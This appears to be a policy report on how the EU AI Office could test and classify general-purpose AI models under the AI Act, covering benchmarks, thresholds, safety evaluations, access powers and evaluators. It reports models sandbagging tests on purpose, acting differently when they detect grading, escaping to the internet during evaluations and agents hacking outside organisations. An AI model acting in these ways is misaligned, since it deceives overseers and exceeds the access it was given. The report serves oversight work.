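Neither figure measures the model's own ability, because one includes another model's answers and the other counts a blocked question as one the model couldn't answer. A customer may well care most about what gets through the filters, but a regulator classifying the model under the AI Act needs to know what the model itself can do, because the provider can change its filters at any time. The test should therefore run without filters.

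Elicitation matters even more for agents, which use tools over many steps. Epoch AI found that one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA-diamond depending on the prompt and settings, a difference that could be due to chance on such a short test. But on SWE-Bench-verified, Epoch AI concludes that the software around the model affects the result as much as the model's ability does.

For agent tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a simple standard set of tools. They think this is enough because the regulator only needs to compare models, not find each one's limits. The argument holds if better tools would help every model equally. If one model would gain much more from them than another, tests using the standard set could rank the two in the wrong order.

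### Deliberate underperformance and models that recognise tests

Developers normally want high scores, but a legal threshold gives some of them a reason to want low ones, because a model just above the threshold brings extra duties. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging".

It is technically easy to make a model underperform on chosen tests. In a 2024 experiment by van der Weij and colleagues, described by Eriksson and colleagues, prompts alone made GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while maintaining their performance on harmless ones. The researchers also trained models to hide particular abilities or to aim for a particular score.

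Developers have shown little sign of dishonest reporting so far. Epoch AI compared developers' published GPQA-diamond scores with its own results. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Epoch measured 84.8%, while Mistral reported 48.6% for a model on which Epoch measured 51.3%. Both differences were within the margin of error. But the companies published those scores for customers, so the comparison can't show how they would behave if a lower score saved them money.

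A model might also underperform without its developer intending it. Experiments in 2025 found that leading models could often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that some deliberately gave wrong answers after reading that a high score would have unwelcome consequences for them. Anthropic's 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5 describes how the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being graded, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a summary by the marketing agency Digital Applied. Benchmarks are especially easy to recognise, since few real users ask multiple-choice questions with ten options.

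Hobbhahn and colleagues deal mainly with providers that cheat. Their countermeasures would work to different degrees:

| Countermeasure | What it would probably catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the provider's reputation | A large drop on a test that customers follow | A drop of a few questions, or a drop on a test that companies no longer publish |
| A ban on training on the test questions | Obvious cases that statistics or a whistleblower reveal | Training on similar questions |
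| Hidden test questions | A model trained to fail the public questions | A model that does worse on anything resembling a test |
| Exact test instructions | A provider that picks poor settings | Weakness trained into the model |
| Using the regulator's result if it is substantially higher | Careless or dishonest testing by the provider | Weakness that also appears in the regulator's test |

The last measure is the strongest, but the AI Office needs enough access and staff to repeat the tests. The measure also applies only when the Office uses the methods the provider claims to have used. A provider that openly chose a weak set-up for an agent test could argue that its own result should stand.

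A provider has the most incentive to understate a model's score when the model is just above the threshold, which is also where concern for its reputation deters it least. Suppose a model's true combined score is 1.05 and the threshold is GPT-4o's 0.99. Four more wrong answers on GPQA-diamond, a drop of two percentage points, would put the model below the threshold. Customers would hardly notice the drop, and no statistical test could distinguish it from bad luck. The regulator should therefore run its own tests on any model that scores just below the threshold, whatever the provider's reputation.

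### Renewing the tests every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose updates every six months, in which the regulator would drop saturated benchmarks, add new ones that meet the selection criteria and reset the threshold. The regulator could publish the new tests as open-source software.

Revising the threshold every six months is sensible. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the threshold would be about 7 points out of date by each revision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the same index.

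Finding good replacements for the benchmarks is harder. Epoch AI has found that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and some now do so much sooner. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer programming test, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended the test in February 2026 as the successor to SWE-Bench-verified, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If the EU had adopted the test on OpenAI's advice, it might have had to replace it at the next revision.

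Scores on other difficult tests have also approached the maximum. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3.

The JRC study's selection criteria make it harder to renew benchmarks quickly. The study suggests more than 100 citations as one sign that the field accepts a benchmark. A new test is unlikely to have that many, and a test old enough to have them has usually had time to leak into training data. Citations are also weak evidence of quality. Eriksson and colleagues note that a benchmark can become a standard just because its creators released it alongside a model that became popular. The regulator would do better to rely on an audit of the questions and accept that some good tests will be new and little known.

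### Measures that are harder to saturate

The Epoch Capabilities Index places results from many benchmarks on one scale, which is one way to keep measuring models as individual tests become too easy for them. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its overall ability. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. Near 0% and 100%, the curve is almost flat, so models of very different ability get similar scores.

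Epoch puts benchmarks on a common scale and gives a model a separate score in a field such as mathematics only if the model has at least two results between 5% and 95% on that scale. The EU could adopt a similar rule for each model. This would be more useful than the JRC's one-point test because it would exclude a benchmark before scores reached the ceiling.

The index has no maximum, but if the best models got nearly everything right on all its benchmarks, Epoch could not tell how far apart they were until it added harder ones. Errors in the benchmark scores also carry over into the index. Epoch reports some evidence that developers who publish their models' parameters optimise for benchmarks more aggressively, so the index may overrate those models.

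Private testers also revise their indices by replacing the tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 the top score of 64.9 in June, its Intelligence Index combined ten benchmarks. By late November, a new version combined nine. Replacing tests keeps an index difficult, but scores from different versions are not comparable.

A different approach is to measure the length of the tasks a model can finish. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, calls this the model's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR works out the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of four hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours.

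A time horizon is much easier to understand than a score on Epoch's index, where the leading models had about 161 in mid-2026. Like the index, it has no upper limit. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, the rise of 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, and the leading models of mid-2026 would have had a time horizon four to five times that of GPT-5, released in August 2025.

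Measuring a model's time horizon still requires suitable tasks. Most of the problems in SWE-Bench-verified take a human engineer less than an hour, so they can't show whether a model can do work that would take a person a day or a week. Testers would need much longer tasks, and would have to pay skilled people to complete them to learn how long each one takes. A long time horizon in programming is also weak evidence of how much a model could help with biology.

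## Tests for specific dangerous capabilities

Two models can have the same combined benchmark score even if one developer trained its model mostly on mathematics and software and the other added a large collection of virology research to its training data. The score wouldn't show which model would be more useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon, because few of the benchmark questions concern biology.

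In a study for the JRC, Vanschoren argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous. A general score also does not measure a model's propensities. A model that is strong in chemistry but refuses dangerous requests is less of an immediate problem than a slightly weaker one that answers them all.

Even a test on the right subject measures only part of the risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a risk assessment also has to consider whether attackers would adopt the model and how much damage they could do with it. For example, suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year and 5% succeed. A powerful model that doubles the success rate for the one attacker in ten who uses it adds five successful attacks, while a weaker model that everyone uses and that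 raises the rate to 6% adds ten.

### The dual trigger

Vanschoren proposes a "dual trigger" for classifying models. One trigger is a threshold for general capability, which a regulator would measure with a set of ordinary benchmarks. The other is a bad result on safety benchmarks, which test for a particular kind of harm. This is one expert's proposal, and the Commission has not adopted it.

The study isn't clear about how the triggers combine. Its recommendations would classify models "based on a combination" of the two, which suggests that a model has to meet both. But Vanschoren also wants safety benchmarks to find dangerous models that are not among the strongest, and they can do this only if a bad safety result is enough by itself. The choice matters for two kinds of model:

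| Model | If either trigger is enough | If both are necessary | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact capabilities, bad safety results | Caught | Caught | Qualifies under Article 51(1)(a) |
| High-impact capabilities, good safety results | Caught | Missed | Qualifies under Article 51(1)(a) |
| Lower capabilities, bad safety results | Caught | Missed | Qualifies only if the Commission designates it |
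| Lower capabilities, good safety results | Not caught | Not caught | Qualifies only if the Commission designates it, for example because of its reach |

Requiring both triggers would not fit the Act, because high-impact capabilities are enough on their own under Article 51(1)(a). It would also let a provider avoid the extra duties by training a frontier model to refuse harmful requests, even though someone else could later remove the refusals with cheap fine-tuning.

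### Which models take the expensive tests

Thorough safety testing needs specialists and a lot of time, so Vanschoren suggests two tiers:

1. Every general-purpose model takes the cheap capability benchmarks, plus some quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. These checks might use simulated conversations with users.
2. A model takes targeted safety tests if it exceeds the capability threshold or is meant for a high-risk field, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure. A model that raised a red flag in the quick checks would not be exempt either.

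A group of experts from several disciplines would set the capability threshold and decide what counts as a red flag. The study gives no figures for either. It also doesn't specify the hardest number to choose, which is how bad a second-tier result would have to be for the model to count as posing systemic risk.

Commission staff are working on the same problem. The Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026) announced an article on how evaluations can provide useful information about risks without being too burdensome. Nine of its authors work at the AI Office and two at the JRC. According to the European Commission's notice, they wrote in a personal capacity, so the article isn't official policy.

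### One model, two triggers

Suppose a company trains a medium-sized model on an unusually large amount of biology. It scores 80% on HumanEval, 35% on MATH-level-5, 70% on MMLU-Pro and 50% on GPQA-diamond. Under the formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues published, its combined score is:

(1.98 × 0.80) + (2.30 × 0.35) + (2.60 × 0.70) + (3.27 × 0.50) − 5.25 ≈ 0.59

If GPT-4o is the reference model, the threshold is 0.99 and the model is well below it. The quick checks also show no sign of manipulation or loss of control. Testing therefore stops here, without a biology test, unless the model is meant for a sensitive field.

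The next step depends on how the company describes its product. If it sells the model as a laboratory assistant, the regulator can reasonably treat biology as a sensitive field and send the model to the second tier. There the model answers specialist questions better than most virologists and complies with 30% of the requests it should refuse. These results would meet the safety trigger, and the Commission could then use them as evidence for a designation, since evaluations are among the criteria in Annex XIII.

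If the company calls the same model an all-purpose assistant, the model probably escapes further scrutiny. This is a serious weakness, because the best reason to have a second trigger is to catch a model that is mediocre overall but exceptional in one dangerous field. The obvious fix is to add short tests of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to the first tier. A hundred multiple-choice questions on each would cost very little, and a surprisingly good result would justify looking further.

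### What tests for the four risks measure

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice names four systemic risks that a provider must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Vanschoren worked from the Code's third draft and surveyed the tests available for each risk in mid-2025.

One survey that Vanschoren cites lists 144 safety evaluations of language models. But many of them cover one narrow topic, and many contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable.

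The main CBRN concern is that a model makes it easier for someone to cause an attack or an accident. A knowledge test compares the model's answers to specialist questions with those of human experts. A refusal test measures how often the model complies with dangerous requests. A model may know a great deal and refuse to share it, so the two tests can give opposite impressions of the same model. The knowledge test matters more for classification because a provider can change which requests the model refuses at any time.

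AI Luminate, a refusal test from the industry group MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including CBRN. Vanschoren reports that many models fail it more than 10% of the time. But an overall failure rate can hide a high failure rate in one important category. Suppose a model fails 60% of the prompts about weapons and 2% of those in each of the other 11 categories. If the categories are the same size, its overall failure rate is 6.8%, so it looks better than a model that fails 10% in every category. A regulator should therefore set a separate limit for each risk.

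Neither kind of test shows whether a model would help a real person. Researchers test this with an uplift study, in which one group attempts a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help and another attempts it without. Such studies need many participants. If 20 of 40 people succeed with the model and 12 of 40 succeed without it, the apparent uplift is 20 percentage points. But the margin of error is about 21 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Halving that margin would take four times as many people.

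Cyber offence has the most mature tests, according to Vanschoren. Meta's CyberSecEval, for example, measures whether a model can carry out parts of an attack and whether it can write convincing fraudulent messages. It also measures how easily an outsider can hijack the model with hidden instructions. This last test measures the model's own vulnerability, so a regulator interested in cyber offence should report it separately.

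Test results depend heavily on how the model is configured. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported in September 2026 that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic had disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so outsiders can't tell how far its safeguards will affect the results.

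The AI Office has some experience with cyber tests. The Office and two other members of an international network of AI safety institutes ran the tests of AI agents in the cybersecurity part of a joint exercise, which the European Commission describes in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

Harmful manipulation means changing people's behaviour in a targeted way that causes serious harm on a large scale, especially over a long conversation. In MakeMePay, a test from OpenAI, one AI tries to persuade another to transfer money. OpenDeception simulates conversations about telephone fraud, product promotion and emotional deception. Both tests are cheap to run because they need no human participants, but a model that manipulates another AI may not be able to manipulate people. Vanschoren's list also includes tests of whether models repeat common falsehoods or produce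 hateful language, but a model that does neither can still be very manipulative.

The study's only measure for loss of control is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A model that can work alone for only a few minutes is unlikely to escape human control, so this measure is relevant, but a model that can work alone for a week may still be fully obedient. A useful test would also put the model in situations where it could get around a restriction and record whether it did.

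Some of the best evidence so far comes from accidents. The Next Web reported that four of Anthropic's models had reached the open internet during badly configured evaluations, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A regulator can learn more about control from these events than from a time horizon, because they show what a model did with access it was not supposed to have. They also show that tests of dangerous capabilities can do harm if the test environment isn't properly sealed.

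Vanschoren accepts that fixed tests will miss harms that nobody anticipated, and says human red-teaming is indispensable. In red-teaming, experts try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Safety benchmarks should also get the same six-monthly updates as capability benchmarks, which seems like the minimum. Vanschoren cites METR's original estimate that time horizons doubled about every seven months. At that rate, after three years a test of long tasks would be used on models with a time horizon about 35 times longer.

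### What the AI Office is buying

The AI Office has begun to commission its own tests. The European Commission's notice for the tender, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five cover the four risks in the Code and "sociotechnical" risks, and the sixth is for software to test AI agents.

Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total budget as €9.08 million. A breakdown by lot appears in a post by someone who works in EU procurement support, SamuelK (2025), in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. The five risk lots come to €8 million, and the sixth lot accounts for the other €1.08 million:

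| Lot | Risk | Budget | Contractors known from their own statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2.0 million | None |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | None |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI (red-teaming subcontractor) |
| 5 | Sociotechnical | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group |

The final contracts may be worth slightly more or less. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), licitatia.ro's listing of the formal call for bids, put the estimated value at €9.33 million. The listing does not explain the extra €250,000.

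Sociotechnical risks include bias, discrimination and threats to health or freedom of speech that emerge when many people use a model. They aren't among the Code's four risks, and Vanschoren notes that the Code emphasizes security and misuse more than most AI safety research does. The AI Office has kept attention on these other harms by funding a fifth lot.

The work on each risk follows roughly the same steps, although its scope varies by lot. Contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a risk model, which sets out how an AI model could contribute to harm. They then use it to develop scenarios and thresholds. The thresholds guide the choice of tests, some new and "private to the Commission" and others already public. The contractors also write a standard procedure and a reporting template so that different people can assess models in the same way. They carry out red-teaming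 and uplift studies on request, and regularly brief the Office on new models, incidents and test methods.

Beginning with a scenario makes sense because a test score has no fixed meaning without one. If an attack on a hospital's computer network requires four separate steps, and an inexperienced group has a 50% chance of completing each, its chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. A model that raises the chance of completing one step to 90% raises the overall chance to only about 11%, but a model that does the same for all four steps raises it to about 66%. A threshold based on one step could therefore be far too strict or far too lenient, depending on how much the model helps with the others.

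The notice ties this work to Articles 89, 92 and 93 of the Act, which cover monitoring providers, evaluating models and ordering a provider to reduce risks or restrict a model. It doesn't mention classification. Reaching a threshold from these contracts would not automatically put a model in the higher tier, though the Commission could use a test result as evidence when it considers a designation.

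### Who is doing the work

FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety research organisation, is the lead contractor for the CBRN lot and announced its role in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors contribute expertise in threat modelling, CBRN threats and building tests. The consortium will also assess frontier models over the project's three years.

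SecureBio (2026) plans to adapt established tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, to the Commission's framework and to write new ones for threats that existing tests miss. It will also test human experts so that the AI Office can compare models' scores with theirs. SecureBio had already won a contract for similar work from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Because SecureBio will both write some of the EU's biology tests and check the quality of the biology testing, the AI Office would be wise to get a second opinion.

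Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) describes a project on sociotechnical risks that runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Technopolis, a consultancy that earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice, is working with TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. They plan to design risk models, tests and a "technical compliance toolkit".

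The lead contractors for cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation do not appear to have made public statements. FAR.AI says it is a red-teaming subcontractor for the manipulation lot but doesn't name the lead. No risk model, threshold or test result from any of the five lots seems to be public, although the work on sociotechnical risks began in January 2026.

The budgets are small for what the contracts cover. Six organisations share the CBRN budget of €600,000 a year, which could pay for a good set of written questions and some red-teaming, but probably not for many large uplift studies as well.

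### Private tests and public tests

Keeping a test's contents secret from providers makes the test harder to game. A provider that has read the prompts in a refusal test can train its model to refuse those prompts and little else. The model then passes but still answers the same requests when users phrase them differently. A provider that knows the questions in a test of dangerous knowledge could train its model to answer them wrongly, which would make the model look safer than it is.

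Another reason to keep CBRN tests secret is that their marking keys must contain correct answers to questions about making weapons, and publishing those answers might help people who want to build such weapons. This concern hardly applies to tests for bias, so the AI Office could reasonably publish much more of its sociotechnical work than of its work on biology.

The main argument against private tests is that outsiders can't find the mistakes in them. OpenAI found serious faults in more than half of the tasks it audited from a well-known programming benchmark, which it could do only because the tasks were public. A private test may be just as faulty. Since the Commission can restrict a model or fine its provider, a provider whose model fails would have good reason to demand the questions and marking key, which the Commission would have good reason to withhold.

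Researchers can't repeat a private test, compare its results with their own or judge whether it measures what the AI Office thinks it does. Providers can't run it during development either, so they may learn of a problem only when the model is finished. Vanschoren favours open-source safety benchmarks partly because a test that everyone can use makes compliance cheaper.

On balance, the questions on the most dangerous subjects should stay private, but almost everything else about the tests could be public. The AI Office could publish the general scenarios, the thresholds, human experts' scores, the margin of error and a few harmless sample questions. It could also release old questions once it has replaced them, unless they are themselves dangerous. Providers could then challenge the method without seeing the current test.

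Someone independent would still have to check the private questions. Members of the scientific panel could do this if they had not helped write the questions. Outside evaluators are another possibility, but the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. The Commission plans to support a new European evaluation capacity in 2027 to evaluate models and the measures providers take to reduce risk. This capacity could also be well suited to auditing the AI Office's tests.

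## How the AI Office can test a provider's model

To get useful results, the AI Office needs to test the right version of a model, with suitable settings and without the provider learning the questions. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act help by letting the Commission demand information from a provider and evaluate the model. The Commission has been able to enforce both powers since 2 August 2026.

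### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation that a provider must draw up under the Act, and for anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's update, reports that the AI Office prefers to start with a less formal "technical compliance dialogue" with the provider. The Office expects these talks to continue, and perhaps intensify, now that it can also impose penalties.

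It sent its first formal requests in August to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Each letter was titled "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses a similar term for a request that a company can decline to answer without risking a fine. The AI Act doesn't distinguish simple requests from others, and Stan notes that a company can be fined just for refusing a request.

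The questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to a Commission spokesman cited in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The article, an AFP report, describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Office asked how developers protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' advice. The answers should help the Office judge how far it can trust the companies' own test results.

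In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the story, says that the AI Office sent requests to the two companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch. In late November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) still listed the Commission's questions to the two companies among the main developments. The Commission does not seem to have announced a formal proceeding against either company, or an evaluation of any model under Article 92.

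*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the incidents have also raised doubts about how far the powers extend. The incidents happened during testing, and the Act excludes research models that are not yet on the market. However, the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from its main training run, and a model can be tested while it is on sale. According to Stan, one of the two OpenAI models involved was the company's flagship, Sol. The exclusion would be little help to OpenAI if customers in the EU could already use Sol.

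### What providers already report

Providers that follow the code of practice have to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time they release the model, which gives the Office a starting point for its own tests. This model report describes how the provider tested the model, what risks it found and why it considers them acceptable. It also includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

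Five samples will usually reveal a fault that affects many of a model's answers, but can easily miss a rarer one. Suppose 30% of the answers in a test broke off early because of a badly chosen text limit. The chance that at least one of the five samples is faulty is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. If only 2% of the answers were faulty, the chance would be about 10%. The Office should therefore ask for many more samples whenever a result looks odd or falls close to a threshold.

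The code also requires providers to have independent outsiders test the model. The two main exceptions are when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the provider searched early enough but found nobody suitable. The AI Office receives any reports the outsiders write and can compare them with the provider's own results. The office can also repeat a public benchmark as an ordinary paying customer, though the result would then reflect any filters on the product.

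A company's employees may know things that no report contains, such as whether the company deliberately chose weak settings for a test. They can tell the AI Office through a confidential whistleblower tool, one of several reporting channels listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Not every large developer has agreed to send model reports. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the duties on evaluation, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to show that it complies with the Act, but the AI Office may have to use Article 91 to get the details that other companies send routinely.

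### Grounds for an evaluation

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds on which the AI Office can evaluate a model, after consulting the board of member-state representatives:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from models with systemic risk, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

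The second ground covers only models that already have systemic-risk status, so it is hard to use when the Office is trying to establish that status. The Office could instead argue that it is checking compliance, since a provider must notify the Commission if its model has high-impact capabilities. That argument is weaker for a model that the Commission might designate for another reason, because its provider would not have broken any duty. A qualified alert that the model meets the conditions in Article 51 would be a firmer basis, because Article 90 lets the Commission use these powers to assess the matter an alert raises.

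Before requesting access, the Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. This could save both sides a lot of work if the explanation is simple.

### The forms of access

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The table lists the forms of access named in the regulation, with an example of what a tester could do with each.

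| Form of access | Example of its use |
|---|---|
| API | Send thousands of questions automatically and record the answers |
| Internal access | Test a version that customers can't use, such as one without filters |
| Source code | See how the provider's software prepares prompts and screens answers |
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | Fine-tune the model to find out whether it is hiding abilities |
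| Hosting infrastructure | Check that the tested model is the one customers get |
| System state | Pause an agent in the middle of a task and change what it has stored |

The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, or more. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify demanding the model's weights for a multiple-choice test. The provider must make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation, so the Office should be able to have the provider remove filters like those on Claude Fable 5 for a test.

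The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the tests, as far as this is necessary to keep them confidential. The EU needs this legal power to stop a provider from keeping the hidden test questions, but it applies only when the Commission has formally requested access under Article 92. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. With voluntary access like this, the confidentiality of the questions depends on what the two sides agree.

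The Commission's decision can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity. An agent test with 500 two-hour tasks would take almost six weeks if the model could do only one task at a time, but less than a day if it could do 50 at once. Without such requirements, a provider could grant access and still make a thorough evaluation impractical.

### Independent experts

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list or by public procurement, and it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Direct appointment is probably the fastest option in an emergency.

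When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with any provider. It must also consider any contracts the expert had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. An organisation contracted to test one company's model in March would therefore have to explain that contract if the Commission wanted it to test a competitor's model in September.

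These criteria are factors to weigh and do not automatically exclude anyone. A strict reading would leave few candidates, because the organisations with the most experience testing frontier models usually got it by working with the companies that make them. The provider can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission can keep the expert even when the objection clearly proves that the expert fails the criteria.

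### Fines, and the provider's right to reply

A provider that intentionally or negligently refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the main rules. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that maximum is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. Equal maximums make sense because a provider with something serious to hide could otherwise save money by refusing the test.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the March draft allowed only 14 days. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry group, called for "significant improvements" to that draft. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts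 this period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

A provider needs to see the questions in a secret test to challenge a bad result, and the implementing regulation also partly resolves this problem. A small number of outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the provider can see unredacted documents, if necessary only on the Commission's premises, and must not pass them on. An expert could therefore look for mistakes in a marking key without the model's developers seeing it. But the right of access excludes the Commission's internal documents, and the regulation doesn't specify whether test questions count as internal documents. If they do, a provider may have to contest a score without anyone on its side having seen the test.

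In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the Commission can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings. For example, it can keep a model off the market. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman raised the possibility of restricting, withdrawing or recalling models.

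### Software for testing agents

Even with full access to a model, a tester evaluating it as an agent has to give it a sealed computer environment and a set of tools, record each action and check whether the task succeeded. The sixth lot of the AI Office's safety tender pays for software to do this.

A shared system should make results easier to compare, because every model would run with the same software around it. The contractors for the five risk lots could add their tasks to it, and the Office could then run them all on a new model without rebuilding each test. Existing platforms of this kind include Inspect, from the UK's AI safety institute, and METR's Vivaria. The EU would probably benefit from building on one of them, since many evaluators already know how they work.

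### Who may evaluate

The AI Office began building contacts among evaluators before it had any power to order an evaluation. It held a workshop on 13 December 2024, for which *Call for evaluators* asked applicants to submit abstracts of their published papers. More than 70 organisations took part, according to the European Commission, and the workshop led to a Network of Evaluators of research institutions, companies and public bodies. The network's first aim was to improve the science of evaluation and bring methods into line with the Act and the code of practice. A second workshop followed in Brussels on 28 April 2025.

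The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) states that people and organisations belong to the network if they attended one of the two workshops and agreed to join, so membership is not a qualification. The call was for an online workshop, tentatively on 15 July 2026, about what should count as a qualified and independent evaluator when a provider hires one under the code. It did not cover the experts the Commission itself appoints under Article 92.

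The AI Office does not seem to have published any requirements since. Until it does, a provider has considerable freedom to decide who is qualified to check its work, and could choose a small consultancy with little experience of biology to test for biological risks. If the requirements were very strict, a provider might not find anyone suitable, and the code would then let it go without an outside evaluation.

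The Office has also invited applications for a workshop on "embedded evaluations", which are carried out by evaluators working inside the company. The application form, the European Commission's *European AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations of GPAI models*, has a section on applicants' experience with risk evaluations.

An embedded evaluator can watch a model develop over months, talk to the people who train it and learn about failures that never appear in a model report. An Article 92 evaluation can include the same technical access, but the Commission needs a reason to start one and will usually start much later. However, an embedded evaluator depends on the company's goodwill and may also have a contract with it. The Commission would have to weigh that contract before appointing the evaluator to an official evaluation, so the people who know a model best could be hard to use.

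### The Office's staff

Counts of the AI Office's safety team in 2026 range from 36 to 40 people. A Commission official told Soares in late July that the team had 38 of the Office's 145 people, and that another 34 worked on regulation and compliance. The safety team therefore has little more than one person per company that received a request in August.

The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. It has also started looking for about 40 contract staff to join during 2027, probably as part of the same expansion. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists building benchmarks and running model evaluations among the technology specialists' possible tasks. If all 40 joined, the safety and compliance teams together would grow by more than half. But the initial contracts last only a year, and applicants must be EU citizens,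 which rules out many people at the leading evaluation organisations in the US and the UK.

The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. His subjects include model testing and evaluation.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a partner in the EU's CBRN testing, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That is sensible for full evaluations, which occupy specialists for weeks, but other models would still need some checks that take less staff time.

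### The case for common standards

Providers, the AI Office and its appointed experts may all test the same model, and they need some way to compare their results. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, an early working paper, proposed four requirements for a good evaluation:

- Internal validity means that the result is true of the model in the test, and doesn't come from chance or a faulty method.
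- External validity means that the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test.
- Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the test with the same data, code and conditions gets a consistent result.
- Portability means that different organisations can easily run the test on their own equipment.

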